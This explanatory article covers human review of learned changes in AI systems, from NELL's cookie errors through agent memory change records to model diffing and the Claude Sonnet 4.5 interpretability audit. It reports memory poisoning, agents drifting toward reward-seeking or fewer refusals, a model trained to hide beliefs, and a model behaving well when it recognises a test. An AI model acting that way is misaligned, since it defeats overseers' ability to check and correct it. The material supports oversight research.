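# Human review of changes in what an AI system has learned, before they are accepted

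## What a learned change is and why people review it before acceptance

Some AI systems keep learning after people start using them. They add facts to a database, write lessons from finished tasks into a memory, or retrain on newer data. Each change alters what the system does later, and some changes are wrong or harmful. Reviewing a change before acceptance means a person examines it and can reject it while the system still runs on what it had learned before. The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a research system of the 2010s, is an early and well-documented example of a system that ran for months with hardly any such review.

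### The Never-Ending Language Learner

In January 2010, Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University started NELL, a program that read web pages around the clock and collected facts from them. They gave it a list of categories (cities, emotions, baked goods) and relations (a team plays a sport), with ten or fifteen true examples of each, and the program looked for more. At first it correctly found baked goods such as pies, breads and cakes, but then its classifier added "Internet cookies" to the category. "It started this whole avalanche of mistakes," Mitchell told the New York Times, as quoted in the Moral Machines blog post *Machine Learning Project at Carnegie Mellon* (2010). Because the program had read "I deleted my Internet cookies", it also classified files as baked goods when it read "I deleted my files".

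NELL did have a checkpoint meant to prevent this, which Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010) described in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*. Four components looked for facts by different methods. One learned phrases that tend to surround members of a category ("mayor of X"), another mined lists and tables on web pages, a third classified noun phrases by their spelling, and the last learned rules for inferring new facts from old ones. Their proposals went into the database as candidate facts, each with a probability and a summary of the evidence. A separate program, the Knowledge Integrator, promoted the best-supported candidates to "beliefs", and the components then retrained themselves on the enlarged set.

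A candidate became a belief if one component gave it a probability above 0.9, or if several components proposed it with less confidence. The phrase-learning component calculated the probability as 1 − 0.5^c, where c is the number of accepted phrases that had extracted the candidate. Three phrases gave 0.875, just below the threshold, and four gave 0.94. The Integrator rejected a candidate that already belonged to an incompatible category, and it checked that the two items in a relation were of the right type. In this first version, it had no way to remove a belief after accepting it.

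Asking for several sources works when the sources make different mistakes. Carlson and colleagues describe a second cookie error, in which two components made the same mistake. The system had already correctly classified "cookies" as a baked good. From that word, the phrase component learned the pattern "X are enabled in", which made "persistent cookies" a candidate for the same category. The spelling component gave a high probability to anything ending in "cookies". Because the two components agreed, the system accepted the belief that persistent cookies were a baked good, although both had started from the same word.

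In 67 days NELL promoted 242,453 beliefs. Human judges checked 100 random beliefs from each third of the run and found 90%, 71% and 57% correct, in that order. The weighted average is 74%, so about 63,000 of the beliefs were wrong. The samples are small (the last figure could be off by ten points either way), but the fall is much too large to be noise. Accuracy fell partly because the easy facts come first, but Carlson and colleagues also say that the system's mistakes led it to learn further mistakes. Most of the categories and relations they sampled separately were more than 90% correct. However, accuracy for card games fell from 40% to 20% to zero as text from casino spam came in, and the category gained 2,472 new beliefs in the last third.

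### What people corrected, and when

During those 67 days people checked only the inferred rules. The rule-learning component ran after every ten rounds of reading, and a person then reviewed its proposals in a few minutes and approved 92% of them. *Never Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010), a set of lecture slides, shows some of the rules that people rejected. One was that if a team plays basketball, it plays in the NBA, which is false for college teams. The program had scored this rule at 0.94, with 35 supporting cases and no counterexamples in its database.

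People did not regularly check individual facts until June 2010. By then precision over the whole database had fallen to 71%, according to the project's web page, as quoted by the website History of Information. About three quarters of the categories and relations were 90% to 99% correct, but many of the others were only 25% to 60% correct. The team began to spend about five minutes on each category and relation every two weeks or so. In the first round they reviewed 182, about fifteen hours of work, and found that 45 needed major correction. As a quick remedy, they deleted everything the program had extracted after a certain date and labeled a few wrong examples as wrong. In a spot test in July, precision was 87%. Deleting bad entries raises the average by itself, so the sixteen-point gain is a poor measure of how much better the program had learned to read.

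People saw rules before NELL used them, but they saw facts only after its components had trained on them.

The imbalance between machine and human effort grew with the database. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) reported that by July 2017 NELL held about 117 million beliefs, 3.81 million of them at high confidence. People had supplied 85,088 corrections over the first 802 rounds, an average of 2.4 per month for each category or relation. By 2017 NELL could delete beliefs that had lost support, and its reading had become more accurate, but it still made the same kind of systematic errors as before. For example, it had learned that some phrases ending in "layer" name positions in a sports team, and it held with strong confidence that "cloud layer" was one too.

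### The terms

NELL's database was a *graph-structured model*, in which nodes stand for things or concepts and links join them. Each link has a relation type, such as "is served with", and a confidence, which is a number showing how strongly the evidence supports the link. *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (2026) writes the same idea as G ⊆ I × R × I, where the graph G is a set of triples, each made of an individual, a relation and another individual. One triple from NELL is (tea, is served with, biscuits). A well-kept link also has *provenance*, the record of which data, session or inference produced it.

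A link of this kind is an *association*. Associations can be vaguer than NELL's, recording only that two things go together, without naming the relation or stating its strength. *Learned structure* is the wider term for everything a system has acquired from data or experience and uses later. It includes graph links, lessons stored as text, and the weights of a neural network, which are the numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output.

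A *candidate change* is one that the system has learned or proposed but may not yet rely on. The *accepted version* is the learned structure that the deployed system relies on. The *review gate* is the step between them, where a person or program accepts, alters, holds or rejects the candidate. NELL's gate was the fully automatic Knowledge Integrator for facts and a person for rules.

### How changes arise

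The cookies came from extraction, the reading of new data, but the learned structure can also change without new data, through inference from existing links. After 120 rounds, people had approved 486 of NELL's 565 learned rules, and those rules had added 3,948 beliefs by inference. The memories of present-day agents, programs in which a language model carries out multi-step tasks, can grow in the same way. The survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) describes agents that derive new facts by following paths through their memory graph, with no new input from outside.

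Consolidation is the rewriting of an agent's memory once duplicates, contradictions and stale entries have piled up. Anthropic's *Dreams*, the documentation of a feature on the company's Claude platform, describes a job that reads a memory store and up to a hundred transcripts of past sessions, then writes a new store with duplicates merged and new insights added. The old store remains unchanged as the accepted version, and the new one is a candidate change that a developer can inspect and then use or discard. Anthropic's *Create a Dream* lists an optional setting that instead writes the result directly into the existing store, leaving no separate candidate to inspect. The company's announcement, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), offers customers a choice between automatic updates and reviewing changes "before they land".

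Finally, retraining changes the weights of a neural network. It may use data that people have chosen or data that the system itself generated.

Changes from any of these routes can be *emergent*, meaning that nobody specified them in advance. NELL's designers at Carnegie Mellon set up a way of learning, and the system came to associate files with food from the data. Many emergent changes are correct and useful, as most of NELL's beliefs were. Others fit the record of past success but work against the people concerned. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer-service agent whose memory links refunds with good ratings, and which starts to offer refunds that nobody asked for. The researchers tested seven leading models of the time on forty cases from sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and ratings followed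 by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had scored well before, against the interests of the user or the business. Because the researchers wrote the histories by hand, the result shows how readily a model acts on such an association once it is in memory, but not how often one forms in real service.

### Why an accepted error spreads

A wrong entry in the learned structure keeps producing wrong answers and makes them look well supported, so checking a single answer protects only the people who would have read it. *MemDoctor* (2026) measured this by planting altered values in the memory of an agent that answers questions about a long dialogue. The failure rate rose by 43 percentage points over the control, 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered record, and 80% of the altered values were still in memory at the end. The experiment covered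 twenty scenes and one model, so the exact figures may not carry over. When the model was asked to find the fault without feedback, it found nothing wrong in two thirds of the cases. With feedback, it mostly blamed the answering step, because the record did seem to support the answer. A person who checks answers against their cited sources could easily make the same mistake.

*When Errors Become Memories* (2026) traced errors over many turns of conversation and found that memory updates usually carried more of the error forward than the conversation did. Repairing the memory helped more than repairing the conversation alone, and repairing both removed nearly all of the error.

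An accepted change can also affect what the system learns later. According to Mitchell and colleagues (2018), a changed belief in NELL could affect only its direct neighbours within one round, but over many rounds its influence could spread through the whole graph as the program revised those neighbours and then their neighbours. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a similar loop in agents that store rules drawn from their own experience. A wrong rule shapes how the agent does its next task, and the record of that task goes into memory. When the agent later draws new rules from its records, the old error can return in different words. Deleting the first rule does not change the records made under its influence or the rules drawn from those records.

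Their proposed solution is to store only the records, derive guidance from them for each task, and then discard it. Across three sets of tasks and three models, this beat storing rules every time, by 4.6 to 18.6 percentage points. That is decent evidence for the design but weaker evidence for the loop, because guidance made for the task at hand might do better for other reasons, and the direct support for the loop is a statistical association between earlier and later rules. Storing fewer inferred lessons would leave people less to review, though the records can still pass errors on.

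By contrast, *MAGE* (2026) describes an agent memory that never removes principles, or lessons from failure and success, once it has committed them. NELL used the same rule in 2010. The rule makes the decision to accept something very important.

### Why the reviewer is a person

Much of a gate's checking can be automated. *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026) puts each proposed memory or graph update through gates that check its format, restrict it to the family of tasks it came from, and merge it with similar entries. *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* allows an update only if the memory stays logically consistent with the definitions and rules of its domain.

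The entry for internet cookies could have passed all of these checks, since it was well formed and NELL's database apparently held nothing that contradicted it. Mitchell and colleagues explain in their 2018 paper that a system that learns by itself can at best detect that it is consistent. It cannot distinguish correct predictions that match correct observations from wrong predictions that match wrong observations. A person brings in knowledge from outside the system, as with the basketball rule. However, *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) notes that wrong records often get into an agent's memory even when people inspect its work.

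### What a reviewer can read

The NELL team could scan a category in five minutes because its contents were words, and a mistake such as "files" in a list of baked goods is obvious. The consequences of a link are harder to see, so a reviewer may need a consequence diff, which lists the conclusions the system gains or loses with the change.

Lessons stored as text are just as easy to read but harder to judge. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent draw strategies from three rounds of software-repair tasks and then gave it harmful coding requests. The agent had refused 99.4% of these requests before, but it refused 54.4% when given its own strategies, even though its weights had not changed. The strategies were advice on fixing software, so a reader checking them for bad engineering would have had little reason to expect the drop in refusals.

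Retraining changes a model's weights, so the reviewer has no written sentence to read. The same researchers trained models with seven billion weights for 200 steps on coding tasks that the models had set themselves, and tested their safety every ten steps. The safety scores fell gradually. The raw difference between two such versions is a list of billions of numbers, and no single number corresponds to "refuses less often". Somebody has to find out which differences matter and describe them in words, which researchers call model diffing. The reviewer then judges that description, which may be incomplete or wrong.

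## Writing a graph or memory change so that a person can judge it

A person can read a new graph link or stored lesson in seconds, but to judge it, they have to know where it came from, what supports it and what the system will do differently because of it. A *change record* is a document that contains this information.

### The fields of a change record

The record starts with the content before and after the change. For a link, this means the two concepts, the relation and the confidence. A change in confidence is easy to overlook because the link's words stay the same, but an increase from 0.6 to 0.95 can raise it above the threshold at which the system acts on the link. For a memory, the reviewer needs the full text of anything that will be deleted. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a format for changes to agents' memories in which a merge, by default, keeps one chosen entry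 and drops its duplicates, so an exception recorded only in a dropped entry is lost.

The supporting passage comes next, quoted exactly. *TripleGrader* (2026), a tool for grading triples automatically extracted from text, relies on people to compare each triple with its source sentence, because extraction sometimes leaves a pronoun unresolved or produces a relation that the text does not contain.

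A reviewer may need to see more than one sentence of the source. In *Vietnamese Legal Ontology*, Bui and Tran Minh (2026) linked published answers to legal questions with the provisions they cite. One answer cites "Clause 3, Article 101 of this Code" but names the code 145 characters earlier. Of 67,868 citations, 48,649 named no law, so the program had to infer it from the surrounding text. The program then checked whether the answer repeated the provision's wording, and confirmed 28% of the citations. Bui and Tran Minh point out that this check confirms quotation, not interpretation, so a provision quoted out of context would pass. The reviewer still has to decide what the passage means.

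*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) points out that when a memory combines several facts, each fact may have support while the relation between them has none. Suppose a user mentions moving to Oslo and, weeks later, a new job. The memory "moved to Oslo for a new job" adds a reason that the user never gave. A reviewer may also reject a true memory if they see only the sources the agent attached, because those can leave out parts of the history that support it.

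The provenance should include the method that produced the claim and whether anyone has confirmed it. Confirmation matters a great deal in agents' memories. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what two personal agents had stored. Of the stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged, the agents had recorded 86% to 100% as confirmed information or facts about the user. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* warns that an agent that reads untrusted web pages may write an attacker's text into its memory, and that later sessions will treat that text as trusted.

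A count of sources can also mislead if the sources aren't independent. *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) studies agents that repeat one another's errors, and scores each candidate memory by how independent its sources are. Five sessions that relied on the same faulty web page amount to one source. NELL's two components were similarly dependent, since both started from the word "cookies". A record should therefore name the original sources as well as count the sessions.

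A confidence figure means little unless the reviewer knows how it was set. *Plant Memory* (Raj, 2026) describes a system that extracts facts about machine failures from factory work orders and sets their confidence by fixed rules. A component gets 0.92 if the order names it and the list of issued parts confirms it, and 0.75 if only the order names it. A type of failure that the program infers from the component gets 0.55. A language model can read the same order as a check. If its reading differs, the program subtracts 0.15 from the confidence and adds a note with the model's alternative.

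These figures measure how well the program read the record, not whether the record was right. A cause copied from the order's "root cause" column gets 0.95 because there is little to misread. But in Raj's simulated data, that column sometimes listed ordinary wear when the real cause was poor lubrication or moisture. In memorywire, confidence is 1.0 unless the agent sets another value, so a reviewer who sees 1.0 may be seeing only the default.

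Checking whether two programs agree helps reviewers find errors, but it can miss most of them. *EviSearch* (2026), a system for extracting data from clinical trials, flags entries for review when its extraction agents disagree. The flagged entries made up 15.6% of the total and contained 40% of the errors.

The record should also list conflicting links, with their dates. A conflict may mean that the older link was wrong, or that it was right and has ended. *LLM Agents for Financial Knowledge Graphs*, a survey by Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), describes how the memory system Zep handles conflicts. A language model compares a new fact with related links, and if they conflict, Zep marks the old link as valid only until the new one takes effect. This works when a company replaces its chief executive, but not when an amended filing lowers last quarter's profit from $200,000 to $150,000, because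 the old figure was never true. The reviewer needs to see whether the system has treated the old link as wrong or as ended.

"No conflicts found" is weak evidence because the search depends on consistent names. *SciKGDash* (John, Auer and Karras, 2026) describes a review dashboard for the Open Research Knowledge Graph, whose contributors model their data freely and have created duplicate relations. A search for conflicts can miss two links that contradict each other if their relations have different names.

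Scope is where, when and for whom the change applies. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) studies memory shared among several users and agents, and stores each lesson with a scope and the situation it applies to. The program that writes the lesson processes one task at a time, so it can make the scope too narrow or too wide. Time matters too, because a link to "Article 111" of Vietnam's labour code can lead to the wrong rule if it doesn't give the version. Article 111 covered annual leave in the 2012 version and covers weekly breaks in the 2019 version.

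Finally, the record should set out how to undo the change. Anthropic keeps earlier versions of a memory for 30 days, and recent versions for longer. There is no restore command, so a developer retrieves the old text and writes it back. Conclusions the system has drawn since the change are harder to undo. Zhang and colleagues describe MemoRepair, which withdraws the summaries and stored outputs that relied on a corrected memory and rebuilds some of them. MemoRepair can find only the dependencies the system recorded.

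Munirathinam's tests show how much undoing a change depends on the other fields. Munirathinam planted 30 harmful entries in a memory and compared seven ways of cleaning it. Deleting everything from untrusted sources did best, scoring 0.64 out of 1 on a measure that combines removing bad entries, keeping good ones and preventing the bad ones from returning. A search for suspicious content scored 0.036. Munirathinam also built the benchmark, so the exact scores deserve some caution. No automatic method removed instructions hidden inside a correct memory from a trusted source without also destroying the correct part. This is a good reason to put one claim in each record, so that the reviewer can accept the fact and reject the instruction that came with it.

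### Structural and consequence diffs

Let G be the accepted graph and G′ the same graph with the candidate change applied. The *structural diff* consists of two sets, the additions (links in G′ but not in G) and the removals (links in G but not in G′). If a link's confidence is not part of the link itself, changing only the confidence leaves both sets empty, so a reviewing tool has to list changed confidences as well.

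The *consequence diff* compares what follows from the two graphs. Let Cn(G) be the links in G and everything the system can infer from them using its rules. When G changes to G′, the system gains the conclusions in Cn(G′) − Cn(G) and loses those in Cn(G) − Cn(G′).

This idea is older than agents' memories. *The Logical Difference for the Lightweight Description Logic EL* (2014) applies it to ontologies, which are formal definitions of the concepts in a field. Two versions count as the same if they give the same answers to every query that matters for an application, however much their text differs. Limiting the comparison to relevant queries also keeps it manageable, since Cn(G) can be enormous. *An Algebra of Lightweight Ontologies* (2018) gives a small real example from FOAF, a vocabulary for describing people and their connections on the web. The January 2010 release implies that no project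 is an image, but the August 2010 release doesn't.

A single link can have many consequences because of inheritance. If n statements apply to every member of a class, putting one item in the class can add n conclusions about it. If m other items sit below that item in the graph, the link can add n(m + 1) conclusions, though the structural diff is still one line. In the Vietnamese legal graph, one "replaces" link between the 2024 Law on Social Insurance and the 2014 law affected 273 published answers that quote the old law. Bui and Tran Minh computed such effects across the whole graph and found 28,540 answers that cite at least one law no longer in force. They queued each answer with the law it cites, the law that replaced it and the date.

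Removals need the same care. Under ordinary logical rules, a new link never cancels an old conclusion, but many practical systems also have default rules, which apply only when the graph has nothing more specific. In those systems, a new link can turn off a safeguard.

Nobody can compute Cn for lessons stored as text, because a language model draws conclusions from them without following a fixed list of rules. Shao and colleagues found a fall in refusals that nobody could have derived from the software-repair advice. The nearest substitute is to run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare the results.

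### An invented example

A hospital has an assistant that answers nurses' questions from a graph of medicines. The hospital, the drug torvamine and the class "Group B sedatives" are all invented. The graph holds 40 statements about Group B sedatives, 31 of them warnings and 9 permissions, and every drug in the class inherits them. It also has a default rule that a drug without a class needs a doctor's approval for each dose. After reading a new article, the system proposes to put torvamine in the class. The record without consequences looks like this:

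| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Add: torvamine, is a, Group B sedative. Remove: nothing. |
| Supporting passage | "Like the Group B sedatives, torvamine helped patients fall asleep sooner." |
| Provenance | One journal article, read by the extraction program; no person has confirmed it |
| Confidence | 0.91, because two extraction methods agreed on this sentence |
| Conflicting links | None found |
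| Scope | All patients, all wards |
| To undo | Delete the link; recheck answers about torvamine given since |

The consequence diff adds the 40 inherited statements, which the tool can group, with the permissions first:

| New conclusions about torvamine | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions: who may give it | 4 | A nurse may repeat the dose once without asking a doctor |
| Permissions: which patients | 3 | Patients with kidney disease may have the full dose |
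| Permissions: substitution | 2 | A pharmacist may supply it in place of another Group B sedative |
| Warnings: other medicines | 14 | Do not combine with opioid painkillers |
| Warnings: existing illnesses | 11 | Do not give to patients with sleep apnoea |
| Warnings: side effects | 6 | Check the patient's breathing after the first dose |

One conclusion also disappears: torvamine no longer needs a doctor's approval for each dose.

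A reviewer who sees only the first table seems to be deciding just how to classify a drug. The passage mentions the drug and the class together, the confidence is high and nothing conflicts. A careful reviewer might notice that "like" compares torvamine with the class without making it a member. A hurried one would probably accept the link without learning that it lets patients with kidney disease have the full dose. The article is about falling asleep and contains nothing on how the kidneys handle the drug.

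The second table gives the reviewer nine permissions to check against the evidence, and the passage supports none of them. The reviewer can now reject the link, hold it until someone finds better evidence, or change the relation to "has a similar effect to", through which nothing is inherited. Grouping also reduces how much the reviewer has to read. If the graph lists five products that contain torvamine, the link adds 240 conclusions, but the reviewer has only 40 different statements to read.

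### Review designs from 2026

Plant Memory and memorywire, both from 2026, show proposed changes to a person. *From Extraction to Governed Memory* (Bykampadi, Mokaria and colleagues, 2026) instead sends each proposed triple to a "domain expert", a language-model agent that owns part of the graph. Review is optional in "dreaming", Anthropic's job for rewriting an agent's memory, also from 2026.

| Design | What the reviewer sees | What the system logs | Reported results |
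|---|---|---|---|
| Bykampadi and colleagues | The triple, its source passage, nearby links and earlier decisions | Owner, decision, reason and evidence | Match with a benchmark; people's later judgements of 120 triples |
| Raj, Plant Memory | The fact, its exact source words, source field and extraction method | Each decision with the reviewer's name, including bulk approvals | Accuracy on 400 simulated work orders |
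| Munirathinam, memorywire | The operation, the original request, a diff against current memory and sometimes the agent's reason | Decision, reviewer, time and optional reason | Software tests and recovery from planted entries |
| Anthropic, dreaming | The whole new store, with the old one unchanged | Versions of each memory and the transcript of the job | One customer's task completion rate |

None of the four papers reports testing how often human reviewers accept wrong changes or reject sound ones. None includes a consequence diff, though the agents in Bykampadi and colleagues' system at least see the part of the graph around the new triple.

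Bykampadi and colleagues show that evidence in a record is of little use unless a reviewer acts on it. They ran four versions of their system on 100 scientific documents and compared the resulting triples with a human-made list. Inserting triples directly gave 2,881, of which 6.6% matched the list. Attaching source passages and checking them automatically barely changed the result, giving 2,912 triples with 6.7% matching. With one general reviewing agent, the system produced 1,599 triples and 10.3% matched. With the domain experts, it produced 1,077 and 12.9% matched. The stricter review also lost good triples, so the share of the list that the system recovered fell from 27% to 20%.

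The percentages are low partly because the list omits many true statements. Two people therefore judged 120 triples against the source text, without knowing which version had produced them, and a third settled their disagreements. They found at least partial support for 34 of the 40 triples found only in the reviewed graph, and for 25 of the 40 found only in the unreviewed graph. The samples are small, but the difference is in the expected direction. Even with the text in front of them, the first two people agreed in only 75% of cases on whether the relation, which names the link, was correct.

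In Plant Memory, the queue shows the facts with the lowest confidence scores first, and the reviewer verifies, corrects or rejects each one. A reviewer can also approve everything above a chosen score in one step, which may affect how closely people check the facts. Wrong causes copied from the "root cause" column have a score of 0.95, so they would come near the end of the queue and could easily be approved in bulk.

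The facts also influence the system before anyone reviews them. When Plant Memory ranks the likely causes of a failure, a verified fact from a work order has a weight of 1, and an unreviewed fact has a weight equal to its confidence. An unreviewed fact with a confidence of 0.95 therefore has almost the same effect as a verified one. An unreviewed statement from a technician has a weight of 1.2, more than a verified fact, and a connected AI agent can submit such statements. However, an engineer must approve new terms in the system's vocabulary before they take effect.

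Plant Memory listed the right cause first in 23 of 28 test questions, compared with 15 for the raw "root cause" column. Before the test, a program had "verified" every fact copied from a structured column, so the result involved no human judgement. Raj says that no study has been done of technicians using the queue, and that their engagement is the main operational risk.

memorywire has a stricter gate when it is on. A memory awaiting approval stays hidden from the agent, and the reviewer can approve it, reject it or merge it with an existing entry. However, approval is off by default, and an agent's memories go straight in unless the request or a policy rule calls for review. An optional setting also learns from the reviewer: after a chosen number of consistent decisions on one kind of change, the system approves that kind by itself and logs each case. Munirathinam plans a study with 10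 to 20 operators, but its main measure is review time. A short review time is compatible with approving every error.

Dreaming gives the reviewer the most to read. A store can hold 2,000 memories of up to 100 kilobytes each, and Anthropic's instructions describe reviewing the new store as a whole, with no mention of a list of changes. A developer can make that list by comparing the old and new stores file by file, though merged entries may have moved between files. Developers can also correct individual memories before attaching the new store to an agent, instead of accepting or discarding all of it.

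OpenClaw, an open-source agent, describes a similar rewrite more readably. It reports how many entries it added, merged and replaced, shows short excerpts of the differences, and keeps a reference to the source lines of each newly promoted entry. It also rejects a rewrite that would lose more than a set share of the earlier entries. These summaries make a rewrite easier to inspect, but OpenClaw checks it automatically, without waiting for a person to review it.

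Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that lets developers trace a memory to the agent and session that wrote it. Anthropic also records whether a user, a service account, an access key or a session made each change. If an insight was drawn from a hundred transcripts, the log may lead only to the dreaming job, and the reviewer would then have to search that job's transcript for the original source. Anthropic reports only one result for dreaming, which is that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests run by Harvey, a company whose agents draft legal documents. That figure counts finished tasks, and Anthropic does not report whether anyone at Harvey reviewed the new memories first.

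## Finding what changed inside a neural network

For a retrained neural network, the change record depends on model diffing to describe the differences in words. Researchers give the old and new versions text to process, then compare either their internal activity or their written answers.

### Comparing the activity inside two versions

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. An activation rarely means anything on its own. A *feature* is a pattern across many activations that tends to occur with one recognisable concept, such as French text or a request for something harmful.

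A *sparse autoencoder* is a small extra network that looks for such patterns. It learns a large dictionary of them and rebuilds each list of activations from a few entries:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the list of activations, each d is a pattern in the dictionary, and each f is the strength of that pattern at this token. Training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero, so a person needs to interpret only a few patterns at a time.

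To compare two versions of a network, researchers run both on the same texts, average each feature's strength over all the tokens, and subtract the old average from the new one. They then rank the features by this difference, with the largest increase first. A language model writes a short label for each feature based on the passages where it is strongest, and the reviewer gets the ranked list of labels.

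The list depends on which texts are used, and a dictionary trained on one version may have no entry for a pattern that exists only in the other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys several solutions. One is to train the dictionary directly on the differences between the two versions' activations. Another is to retrain the old version's dictionary in stages, first with the old version running on the new training data, then with the new version running on the old data, and finally with the new version running on the new data. A feature that appears only in the last stage probably came from the model's retraining, because neither the new data nor the new version produced it separately.

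A *crosscoder* learns one dictionary for both models. Each entry has two patterns, one for rebuilding model A's activations and one for model B's, and their relative size shows which model uses the entry:

R = ‖dᴬ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖)

If R is close to 1, only model A uses the entry; if it is close to 0, only model B does; and if it is around 0.5, both do. The two models can have different designs, which is useful when a developer replaces a model instead of retraining it.

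Crosscoders tend to miss new concepts. Training favours shared entries because they help to rebuild both models at once, so it may merge a new concept with a similar old one. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) compares this to a bilingual dictionary that translates the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", so that an editor looking for new words would miss it. The tool, described in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026), therefore reserves part of its dictionary for each model. An entry reserved for one model can't help to rebuild the other, so training doesn't push it to become a shared one.

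Crosscoders can also miss changes made by retraining for a narrow purpose. A crosscoder can use only a limited number of entries at a time, and a small, rare change adds little to its total error, so it uses its entries on common features that both versions share. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for failing to predict the difference between the two versions' activations, and excluded shared entries from that prediction. They tested it on ten models that researchers had trained to have a known behaviour, such as believing a false fact or giving risky financial advice. Among the three top-ranked features for each model, they found features that changed the planted behaviour when strengthened or weakened.

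### Comparing what two versions write

Before a model writes a token, it gives every possible token a score, called a *logit*. A higher score means a higher probability. *Logit-difference amplification* exaggerates whatever retraining did to these scores:

amplified = new + α(new − old)

Setting α = 0 gives the new version, α = −1 gives the old one, and α = 1 doubles the change from old to new. Suppose the odds of writing "delete" instead of "keep" are 1 to 10,000 in the old version and 1 to 1,000 in the new one. With α = 1 the odds are 1 to 100, so a reviewer who reads a few hundred replies has a good chance of seeing "delete".

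If α is too high, the text becomes incoherent. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) points out that some changes are so small that detecting them would need an α that high. Its method uses a set of ordinary web pages instead of generating text. At each position in those pages, it records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then lists the tokens it recorded most often.

Kocher and colleagues tried this on a model that researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about the preferences of AI reward models, which are programs that score answers during training. The researchers had then trained the model again to hide those beliefs. Tokens on the resulting list related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, the list included "chocolate", and one belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. A reviewer who sees "chocolate" on the list still has to question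 the model about chocolate to find out what it learned. The choice of text also matters. One belief concerned colour words in Spanish answers, and colour words appeared only when Kocher and colleagues used Spanish or multilingual text.

A *diffing agent* is a language model that sends questions to both versions of a model, reads the answers and chooses what to ask next. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave its agent only the answers, with up to ten rounds of questions and up to five sampled answers to each question. The team told the agent to assume that the two versions were identical until it had strong evidence otherwise. The agent ran 50 times for each pair of models, from different starting prompts, and in each run it either described a difference or reported that there was none.

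These descriptions are easy to review because a person can judge whether a change is welcome without knowing anything about activations. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Pro refused a request about weapons or violence, it often added the number of a suicide helpline, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Developers often release a model with a *system card*, a report on the model and the tests it went through. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the company's first to include tests of the model's internals. The main finding from those tests was about the other tests in the card.

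One of those tests had 100 invented scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions (the kind of harmful actions its developers had tried to train out of it), but in more than 80% of cases it wrote that the situation looked like a test. The perfect score could mean the model had improved or that it behaves well when it recognises a test, and it was impossible to tell which from the answers alone.

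Anthropic's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a version saved during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They checked that it also worked on other saved versions. Then they compared an early version with the final one on eight sets of text. These are the five features that rose most on three of the sets, with an asterisk where people had rewritten the automatic label:

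| Rank | Invented temptation scenarios | Blackmail scenarios | Ordinary chat questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fake or suspicious content* | Machine-generated text* | Beginning of a user's question |
| 2 | AI refusal and cautious language | Rationalism and AI safety* | Colon after the user label |
| 3 | Word fragments | Structured formal text | Fragments of mathematical and technical terms |
| 4 | Structured document formatting | Sexual roleplay* | Another colon after the user label |
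| 5 | Harmful "how to" requests | Fake or suspicious content* | First word of a user's message |

Much of this is useless to a reviewer, especially the right-hand column, where training had mostly changed how the model represents the layout of a chat. The researchers followed up four features: fake or suspicious content, machine-generated text, rationalism and AI safety, and fictional content, which ranked seventh on the blackmail scenarios. All four fit the idea that the model had become better at noticing invented situations. The researchers measured the features only on the prompts in the temptation scenarios, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have caused the increase there. The features barely changed on ordinary documents of the kind used in early training.

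People's judgement played a large part in this. The card has six ranked lists of ten features, and 13 of the 60 entries have a rewritten label. Those 13 entries cover five features, including all four that the audit followed up. It makes sense to examine the most important features more closely, but the card shows only the final labels, so readers can't tell how much the rewriting changed their meaning.

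Logit-difference amplification gave a similar result. When Anthropic amplified the difference between Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, and Sonnet 4.5, the amplified model mentioned tests more often and earlier in its answers. In one scenario, it mentioned a test when Sonnet 4.5 did not. The method also revealed a side effect that nobody was looking for. The amplified model was blunter, and sometimes began by offering the user "a reality check". Anthropic attributed this to training against flattery, and suggested that more of it could make the model rude.

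**The suppression test.** The researchers then weakened 14 patterns that might help the model recognise tests, one at a time. Ten were features from the dictionary, including the four above. They made the other four by subtracting the activations for one sentence from those for another, such as "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario". They pushed the activations away from the chosen pattern at every token, hard enough to have an effect without making the model write nonsense.

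Suppressing any one of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also increased misaligned actions, from none in the 100 scenarios to at most 8–9%, though for most of the 14 the rate was 5% or less. Claude Sonnet 4, with nothing suppressed, took misaligned actions in about 11%. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features equally strongly. The model then mentioned tests slightly less but still took no misaligned actions, so the increase wasn't a general effect of disturbing the network.

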